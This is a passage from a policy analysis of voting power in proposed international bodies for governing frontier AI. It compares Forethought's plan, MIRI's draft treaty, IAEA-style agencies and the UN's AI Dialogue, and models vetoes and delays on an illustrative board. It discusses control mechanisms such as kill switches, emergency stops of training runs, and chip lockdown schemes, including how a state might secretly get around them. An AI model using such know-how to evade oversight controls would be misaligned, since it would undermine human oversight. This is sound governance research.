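Even in the first row, the best case for outsiders, the founders can pass every major decision alone if all nine agree, because they hold 67 per cent of the votes and need 66.7 per cent. If a founder with an average holding disagrees, the other eight have about 65 per cent and need outside votes. The outsiders' 33 per cent is about a third of a percentage point short of a blocking minority, so they can block a decision only with a founder's help.

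If the reserve does not vote, the founders can lose the votes of three average-sized members and still win. The outsiders hold about a quarter of the votes, so they would then need roughly half of the votes held by America's eight partners to block a decision.

The last two rows apply at the start of the project, before other countries have bought equity, and would also apply if companies bought all of the 23 per cent. In both rows the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty it could make every major decision without any ally's support, including which countries are in good standing and how to amend the treaty. Under the summary's rule it would also need the support of at least five other founders.

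The founders' test does less for countries outside the group. It protects America's partners, because the United States cannot bypass them by getting votes elsewhere. Without the test, once other countries had bought equity, Washington could seek the extra votes it needed from either its allies or the outsiders. Outsiders could then bargain with their votes, as elected members of the Security Council do.

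Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment get a seat on the board. Forethought expects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A 1 per cent share of a project that size would cost $10 billion, over twice what all donors initially pledged to the GEF for 2026–30, and would carry roughly one vote in a hundred. The 23 per cent could pay for at most 22 more seats.

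A country that relied on the reserve would fall far short of a seat. Half of the reserve is split equally among countries, so if all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified, each would receive about 0.03 per cent. The other half is divided by population, so a country with 1 per cent of the eligible population would get another 0.05 per cent. Its share of the profits might be worth having, especially if AGI proved as lucrative as Forethought expects, but it would keep that share only while the members voted that it was in good standing.

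Besides their votes, the founders would have two other protections. The summary gives the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. It also splits the encrypted model among the founders, so that nobody can use it unless two-thirds of them agree. Both measures could restrain the United States after it had won a vote. Countries that joined later would have neither. The draft treaty's section on governance covers where the data centres would be but does not mention the switches or the split.

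One reader of the note called the result a "permanent world dictatorship" by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The reader mistakenly assigned those five countries the 67 per cent that belongs to all nine founders. The complaint still has some force, because the United States can block everything and decide most things. Forethought agrees that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but argues that Washington would not accept less influence and that the realistic alternative is American control with no partners. That may be right about American politics. Countries such as India and Nigeria would then have a reason to take the benefits on offer, but little reason to regard the project's decisions as their own.

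### An agency without a board

Proposals modelled on the IAEA seem more favourable to excluded states, because non-weapon states hold most of the votes on the IAEA's board. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether states and companies meet them, and spread access to AI. Belfield sets out five phases for establishing it, from testing new models to inspecting data centres. His description of the agency does not include a governing board, so it leaves open who would have seats and how they would vote.

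The board would matter a great deal because Belfield pairs the agency with the Secure Chips Agreement, under which participating states would sell advanced AI chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards. Companies need each new generation of chips to keep up, so a country that failed to meet the standards would fall behind within a few years, or even months. A finding that a country had failed would be enough to stop these sales, whereas serious penalties at the IAEA depend on the Security Council.

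Whoever makes the finding would therefore hold the real power, and Belfield does not settle who that is. If the agency had a board like the IAEA's, countries without frontier AI might have enough votes to decide which of them could buy chips, but they could not make anyone sell. The supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Belfield notes that the agreement needs the active participation of only a small group. If the board voted to certify Saudi Arabia, for example, an exporter that disliked the decision could keep its own export controls.

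The founding membership would also favour the exporters and their allies. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which he lists in ten countries and the European Union. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes China. He acknowledges that critics may see "an unfair divide" like the NPT's, and expects large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. He answers that American export controls will exist anyway, and the agreement would at least offer a way to get them lifted. This is a fair point for countries that the controls already affect, but it has less appeal for a country that can buy chips now and might lose that access.

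In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both worked with the UN's AI advisory body, propose a "globally representative" agency. It would gather evidence, support common standards for testing and reporting incidents, help governments regulate, and give them a place to share information about frontier risks. They stress that it would not license every model. They do not mention a board or votes either.

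Their agency would begin as a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, because waiting for every government would mean "paralysis". They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states among the states that could build momentum. None is in Africa or Latin America. The founders would presumably write the first rules, and late arrivals would have to ask for seats, as African states had to at the IAEA. The coalition could avoid this by allocating seats before it opened, including some for regions that had not yet joined.

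Chesterman and Hall also want to stop the United States and China from holding the process "hostage". A coalition without those two countries could form quickly and treat its members more equally. But it would have no authority over most frontier developers, so its members' votes would decide only their own actions. Britain or France might still accept a seat because their institutes would benefit from common tests. A poorer state would mainly gain expertise.

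### What exists now

None of the proposed bodies exists. The UN has two new AI bodies, both set up by General Assembly resolution 79/325, but neither has power over frontier developers. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, but their governments do not gain seats through them. The experts wrote their report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do.

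States take part in the other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN Secretary-General said it "gives every country a seat at the table", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, neither a leading AI power. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports over 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and describes the Dialogue as the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate.

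Attending the Dialogue in Geneva was a real change for states outside the frontier. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* counted 118 UN members outside every major initiative. At least 95 or so of them must have attended, because at most 75 of the states there could have been other UN members. They got a place in the discussion within a year, while Kazakhstan took about 30 years to get into an area group at the IAEA. But the Dialogue could easily admit everyone because no state had to give up a vote to make room.

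As of December 2026 the Dialogue has met once, and it will next meet in New York in May 2027. Developers might replace a new model in the ten months between sessions, before a government could discuss it there.

A proposed UN AI fund is at an early stage, and the proposal carried over to the General Assembly session that began in September 2026. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, said in July that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). If donors pay for such a fund, recipients will have to negotiate voting terms like those the GEF and the Global Fund already have.

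The other initiative is the AI for Good Global Commission, launched in Geneva just after the Dialogue. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The American and Chinese governments are absent, as are civil society and academics, some of whom protested in an open letter. Nvidia has a seat while most governments do not, but a seat carries little power because the commission cannot make rules.

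### The charge that it is a performance

At the Geneva summit that followed the Dialogue, someone asked Baerbock how the UN could give developing countries real power over AI rather than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states", and that getting them to agree was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, considers binding global rules essentially unachievable in the current climate. Lamanauskas said this leaves "national frameworks applied globally", along with company policies that apply to users wherever they live. On his account, the US, China, the EU or a company sets a developing country's AI rules, regardless of what its diplomats say in Geneva.

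Governments' statements at the Dialogue also support the critics. The statements show that participants did not agree on what the problem is, and without that agreement the meeting cannot put much pressure on a frontier state. EJIL: Talk! found that the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Japan nor Türkiye mentioned human rights, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI based on human rights law. Participants often asked for some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

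The same analysis did find that the Dialogue might produce commitments on one subject, access to the technology and the ability to regulate it. Governments had wanted this beforehand. In about 1,500 written submissions, they were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Many excluded states may therefore care less about a vote on American training runs than about computers, skills and affordable models. To them, the Dialogue would be performative if it failed to deliver those, and its lack of votes would matter less.

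Defenders of the UN process also claim that governments can now argue from the same evidence, since the panel published its report a week before they met. This most benefits states with no testing institute of their own, which would otherwise have to rely on what companies or foreign governments told them. MIRI's draft would not provide this benefit, because under it the most detailed information would go to Washington and Beijing. But governments do not have to act on the evidence, and according to Stokel-Walker the panel itself warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late.

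The other claim is that openness gives the process a standing that smaller groups lack. Chesterman and Hall contrast it with a plan for an American-led forum that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published days before the Dialogue. His plan did not mention the UN. They accept that UN processes are slow, but say that no club of powerful states or companies can claim to give every country a seat. A universal forum can make it more awkward for a frontier state to present rules written with a few allies as the world's rules. But a government that has decided to go ahead can do so despite the awkwardness, as the American vetoes on Gaza showed.

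Even Baerbock did not want governments to wait for the Dialogue. She told reporters that states could act before all 193 had agreed, as coalitions from several regions had done on climate change and human rights. If most action comes from such coalitions, the important seats will be in them, and participants in the Dialogue will learn of the results afterwards.

Excluded states might gain more from technical standards, though ministers seldom take part in setting them. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it calls the first international standard for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend. Chinese institutions have been particularly active in this work. A state-backed academy leads the effort to turn the standard into a working test system, and Chinese officials or companies are prominent in several related groups. A cybersecurity strategist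 who chairs an ITU study group complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

Standards are usually voluntary, but buyers and lenders often insist on them, and whoever writes a test decides what counts as a safe model. A country with a few good engineers could influence that decision for less than a 1 per cent share of Forethought's project would cost. The difficulty is finding enough staff, as it is with drafting on the Security Council. The Chinese academy can send specialists to every meeting of a working group, while a small ministry may have one official to cover all of AI.

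## What excluded states could veto, delay or comment on in a frontier AI body

Proposals for AI bodies leave most voting rules open, so the rules are easier to compare on a board invented here for illustration. It has 20 seats with one vote each. Eight belong to privileged states: frontier states such as the United States and China, and suppliers of chips or chipmaking equipment such as the Netherlands and Japan. The rest are constituency seats for the excluded states. If every UN member joined, about 185 countries would share these 12 seats, roughly 15 to a seat.

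### Four rules on a 20-seat board

Suppose all 20 board members vote yes or no on approving something, such as a large training run.

| Rule | What approval takes | What stops approval | Can the 12 excluded seats stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 of 20 votes | 10 votes | Yes, if 10 agree |
| Two-thirds in each group | 6 of the 8 and 8 of the 12 | 3 of the 8, or 5 of the 12 | Yes, if 5 agree |
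| Approval unless rejected | No votes | 14 votes, including 5 of the 8 and 7 of the 12 | No |
| Call-in | Nothing, unless 4 members ask for a full meeting | Depends on the rule at that meeting | No, but 4 can delay it |

Under a simple majority, the 12 excluded states could pass any proposal with a vote to spare, even if all eight privileged states opposed it. It seems unlikely that either the United States or China would sign a treaty with this rule. The rule also makes the excluded states easy to divide, since the eight need only three of the 12 to win a vote.

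If a proposal needed two-thirds of the votes in each group, similar to the Global Fund's rule, the eight privileged states would need the votes of eight excluded seats to pass it. Three privileged states could also block a proposal that had the other 17 of the 20 votes.

The seabed rule, under which an application is approved unless it is rejected, is much worse for the excluded states. If all 12 of them and four of the eight privileged states voted to reject an application, it would still pass, because rejection requires a majority of the privileged states.

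A call-in rule like the GEF Council's for projects would let any four members send a training run to a full meeting for a decision. If approval there requires two-thirds of each group, four excluded states that call in a run need only one more vote to stop it. If the meeting uses the seabed rule, they can probably only delay the run. Privileged states could also use the call-in, for example against a rival's training run.

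### The default outcome

The value of a veto by five excluded states depends on the default outcome, because blocking a licence stops a training run but blocking a restriction lets one go ahead. The table shows how many excluded seats it takes to stop a run that all eight privileged states support.

| Rule | Large runs need a licence | Large runs are free unless the board restricts them |
|---|---|---|
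| Simple majority | 10, voting against the licence | 11, voting for a restriction |
| Two-thirds in each group | 5, voting against the licence | Even 12 are too few, because 6 privileged states must vote for the restriction |

If training runs require a licence, opponents need only a blocking minority to stop one, but if they do not, opponents need the full required majority. With all 20 votes counted together under a simple majority rule, opponents need 10 votes with licensing and 11 without it. Under a two-thirds rule they need 7 with licensing and 14 without it, so the gap widens as the required majority rises.

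Excluded states that want to restrain frontier AI development should therefore ask for a high voting threshold if the treaty bans unlicensed runs, and a low one if it does not. Frontier states have the opposite interest. If excluded states secure separate two-thirds counts before negotiators decide whether unlicensed runs are banned by default, they may give three privileged states a veto over every new rule.

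No treaty requires frontier states to hold a licence today, so they would be giving up that freedom if they signed a treaty that did. This would be a bigger concession than any number of board seats, and excluded states could most easily demand it before signing away their own right to develop frontier AI.

A practical reason to require licences in advance is that a finished model is software and easy to copy, while the training run that produces it needs a great deal of equipment and electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that if current trends continue, the largest runs in 2030 will use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips' worth of computing. Inspectors could hardly miss a project of that size and could stop it before the model existed.

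Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a scheme in which a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip would enforce an agreed set of rules. Each version of the rules would expire after a set period, for example three months, and a chip that had not received the next version would lock down. Major states or blocs, called *approvers*, would all have to sign each new version.

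If nothing else changed, any approver could then shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse in order to disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting, for example, a majority of approvers extend the old rules. They also suggest that smaller states, none of which could get a veto over changes alone, could get one by acting together as one approver.

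On the illustrative board, if an extension took 11 votes, excluded states holding ten seats could block it, and the chips would lock down. But that would also disable the chips in their own countries, so few governments would carry out the threat. Aarne and Petrie mention a narrower version in which a lapse stops chips used for AI research but not chips that run existing models. Excluded states could use that veto with little harm to themselves, so the frontier states would fight it hardest. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to refuse any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

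### One meeting's delay

Missing one meeting of the GEF Council delays an environmental project by about six months, but the project can usually still go ahead. The same delay could leave an AI company behind the frontier.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A six-month delay is nearly four times as long as that median stay.

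A company that had to wait six months would fall behind by most of a model generation. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would rise about seven points in six months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, differ by about eight points.

How a delay affects a country depends on whether its competitors also have to wait. A six-month delay for American companies alone would use up most of their usual lead over Chinese ones, though Epoch AI has found gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If Chinese companies faced the same delay, neither country would gain on the other.

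Special meetings can reduce the delay. The GEF can call one with four weeks' notice, and the best score rises by only about one point in that time. The rules of an AI board could require a meeting within four weeks of a call-in and let the licence take effect if the board reached no decision. A developer that applied before its data centre was ready would then lose little time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists the slow pace of diplomacy relative to AI among the limitations that any AI institution would have to plan for, and a fixed deadline would address at least part of that problem.

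The board could not examine every model. Epoch AI's table lists new models from nine developers in April 2026 alone: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. How many would have come before the board depends on the threshold. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's model took about 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which would have made it illegal. Epoch's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half the level at which Forethought's plan would require approval, so a veto over licences at that level would have had nothing to block.

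### Decision by decision

A veto, a delay and a right to comment suit different decisions. The table shows one way to assign them on the illustrative board, assuming a treaty that requires a licence for large training runs.

| Decision | Default outcome | Power for the excluded seats | Most likely to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing a run that meets the rules | Staff license it | Delay | Frontier states, AI companies |
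| Raising the compute threshold | It stays where it is | Veto | Frontier states, chip suppliers |
| Lowering the compute threshold | It falls on a schedule | A vote, but no veto | Frontier states, some excluded states |
| Ordering an emergency stop | Technical head decides | Comment | The developer's government |
| Lifting a stop early | It stays for 30 days | Veto | The developer's government |
| Admitting a new frontier state | No admission | Veto | Existing frontier states, the applicant |
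| Budget | Last year's budget continues | Delay | The largest contributors |
| Publishing inspection findings | Publication | Comment | The inspected state |
| Cutting off access to models | Access continues | Veto | Frontier states |

Aarne and Petrie warn that a controlling group of states could write rules to slow one country's models or force it to share technology. The temptation is stronger when the board votes on a single training run, because the vote affects a specific company and country. It therefore makes sense to give excluded states a veto over the general threshold but only the power to delay individual licences.

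Technical staff would license runs that met the rules. Any four members could refer a run to the board, which could refuse it only with 14 votes, including a majority of each group. Excluded states would find this frustrating because they could not refuse a run alone, but a general limit would already constrain the run.

A small government might also hesitate to call in an American project by name, so automatic triggers would help. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests extra scrutiny when a data centre's computing does not match its declared work, when a credible outsider reports a violation, when an operator misses a reporting deadline, or when a run passes an agreed compute threshold. The board could treat any of these as a call-in, so no member would have to make the accusation.

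Excluded states should be able to veto raising the computing threshold, but not lowering it. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. After a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore allow a model that would have needed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. The limit would keep weakening each year unless the board lowered it.

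If raising the threshold took two-thirds of each group, five excluded states could block it. Lowering it should be easier. The treaty could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level each year unless two-thirds of each group voted to pause, so three cautious privileged states or five cautious excluded ones could keep the cuts going. Frontier states would rightly object that nobody can forecast technical progress so exactly. They could ask for a review every few years, but the cuts should continue until the review ended. Some excluded states would also object, because the threshold would bind their own universities and companies.

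MIRI's draft has a faster route, which lets the head of its technical body change a threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The illustrative board could adopt the same rule and let 11 votes keep the change in force after 30 days. The 12 excluded seats could reach 11 votes on their own, so the privileged states would probably demand a separate count.

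Neither group should be able to block an emergency stop. In MIRI's draft, the technical body can order a run paused when monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, until the body considers it safe to resume. A vote of 20 governments would take too long. Members should hear the reasons within days and be able to question them, but at that point they need only a right to comment.

The developer's government will usually want to lift the stop, since each week costs money, while other countries share the danger. For the first 30 days, an early restart could require two-thirds of each group, so five excluded states could block it. After that, the stop would lapse unless 11 members voted to renew it. The excluded states could renew it alone if 11 of their 12 agreed, and the other eight members would need the support of two excluded states to end it.

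Frontier states would probably ask to count renewals by group instead. Three privileged states could then end any stop after 30 days, and one of them could be the developer's own government. Excluded states should resist that change more than almost any other, even if they have to accept a shorter renewal period in return.

**New frontier states.** Another frontier developer is another possible source of accidents, but it also shows that a state can leave the excluded group. Both interests justify giving excluded states a vote on new frontier states. Requiring approval by two-thirds of each group would give five excluded states a veto.

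Excluded states might use their power to block admissions against each other. Pakistan, for example, could look for four partners to keep India out. A published test covering matters such as security and past compliance would make this harder to defend but would not prevent it. The existing frontier states might also refuse a newcomer, because it would compete with their companies and because, if the privileged group grew to nine, blocking a proposal there would take four members instead of three.

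As at the IAEA, excluded states have little use for a budget veto, because they need the inspectors. If the treaty provided no money without an agreed budget, three privileged states could stop inspections of their own data centres by voting no. Last year's budget should therefore continue if the board cannot agree on a new one. The excluded states would keep a right to send the draft back once, and inspections would continue during the delay.

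Continuing last year's budget still somewhat favours the frontier states, because the same number of inspectors would have to cover more data centres each year. A treaty could tie the budget to the number of registered chips. The biggest contributors would dislike that, and they could still pay late or not at all.

**Inspection findings.** Excluded states need to know whether a frontier state followed the rules, but they do not need its training code. MIRI's draft gives technical staff supervised access to code and data, requires a log of who looked at what, and forbids inspectors to take storage devices off site. The board could similarly separate findings from sensitive details. Every member would receive the conclusion and the reasons for it, and a small group of security-cleared experts, some nominated by excluded states, would check the details.

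The findings would become public after 30 days. The inspected state could ask the expert group to remove a passage that revealed a trade secret or an uncorrected security weakness, but it could not suppress the conclusion. Excluded states could comment on the findings before publication but not change them. A published breach would be hard for a frontier state to explain away, so its government would try during the treaty negotiations to get a veto over publication.

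**Access to models.** Under Forethought's plan, countries in good standing receive cheap but restricted access to AI through an interface that lets them use a model without holding a copy. On the illustrative board, the treaty could guarantee this access to every state that kept the rules and require a two-thirds vote in each group to withdraw it. Five excluded states could then block the withdrawal of a sixth state's access. This veto has little to do with safety, but many excluded states would probably value it more than any power over training runs.

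The guarantee's value depends partly on the alternatives. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. A country with enough chips could manage with open-weight models for most purposes. The guarantee would matter much more if the treaty also restricted open-weight releases. A board vote also could not make a company offer good prices or service.

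Publishing a model's weights is harder to settle because it cannot be undone. Forethought treats it as a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. Requiring two-thirds of the votes in each group would be sensible here too, though excluded states would usually ask for publication and privileged states would usually block it.

### Speed, secrecy and expertise

Under the division above, one official can order a stop and members can only argue about how long it lasts. This partly answers critics who would say that a larger board is too slow for emergencies. Aarne and Petrie raise a harder problem. When every approver must agree to a new restriction, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is likely to include a more reckless one. Giving excluded states a veto over new safety rules would make this worse, so the vetoes in the table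 mostly apply to decisions that loosen the limits.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A constituency representative would have to report to about 15 governments, and Forethought lists information security among the problems that grow as more countries take part. Separating conclusions from details would reduce the risk, since a leaked conclusion does not help anyone train a model. But a conclusion such as "The developer failed its test for dangerous biology" would show a hostile government which model to steal, so the expert group would sometimes have to delay releasing even the conclusion until the developer had secured the model.

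Representatives may also not understand what they are voting on. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion piece by a nuclear specialist who worked at the IAEA, describes senior officials from developing countries whose home governments had few experts in the fields those officials oversaw. It reports the same pattern on the UN's AI panel, where, by its count, more than two-thirds of the members come from the global North or hold a second nationality there. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, more delegations were absent than abstained or voted against it combined, and small island states and smaller African countries were absent especially often.

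Such absences would matter on the illustrative board. If five of the 12 excluded representatives missed a meeting on a licence, the 14 votes needed to refuse it would have to come from all seven remaining representatives and seven of the eight privileged states. An alternate for each seat and remote voting would partly solve this problem. The body could also pay for technical advisers who worked only for the constituency seats, which would cost little compared with a single training run.

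Envoy's larger complaint is that a country lacks its own laboratories, and advisers would not change that. But several of the proposed vetoes call for judgement about acceptable risk and which states to trust, and a government does not need an AI industry to have a view on those. Expertise matters more for call-ins, because a member that could not read a safety report would have trouble knowing which run to challenge, and four such members would have the same trouble.

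### Patrons, favours and walkouts

A frontier state might recruit excluded states to vote for it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that AI bodies stop powerful states from shielding themselves, as permanent members of the Security Council can. Under the two-thirds rule, a frontier state would need five of the 12 excluded seats to block a decision in that group. With two allies among the eight privileged seats, it would not need any excluded states, so safeguards against shielding have to start in the privileged group.

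One remedy is to bar a state from voting on its own case. If one of the eight members were excluded from a vote on lifting a stop, five of the remaining seven would have to approve, and the state concerned would need three allies to block it instead of two. This is a small gain if the state has many allies on the board, as the United States probably would. Companies could also be patrons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns of capture by industry, and a company that trained a ministry's staff or built its data centre would have some influence over that state's vote.

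Excluded states might also sell their votes for unrelated favours, as some temporary members of the Security Council probably have for aid. Separate counts make this harder, because the united eight then need eight excluded seats to license a run, instead of the three most willing to sell. Buying off a delay would be worth less than buying off a veto, because the buyer could wait four weeks instead.

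Not every such trade is corrupt. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome a group's power to hold up the system if it forced others to share AI's benefits more equally. Excluded states that agreed to a higher threshold in return for cheaper access to models would be using their seats for a purpose related to the treaty. If they agreed in return for a port or an arms deal, citizens elsewhere would bear the extra risk without sharing the benefits. Publishing votes and reasons would make the second kind of deal easier to notice but also easier to enforce, as at the Security Council.

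A walkout is the hardest threat to answer. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and that states can leave with limited consequences. The United States or China would have much more leverage than North Korea did. Chip suppliers on the board could refuse to sell to a state that left, and chips that lock down without regular updates would make leaving more painful. But Aarne and Petrie concede that no mechanism would stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without the controls.

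A frontier state stays in the treaty mainly because it can learn about its rivals and limit them. A veto over raising the threshold holds American and Chinese companies to the same limit, so each government has some reason to accept it as long as it believes the other is complying. A veto over a particular American training run would hold back only the United States, and a president under pressure to stay ahead of China might leave the treaty over it.
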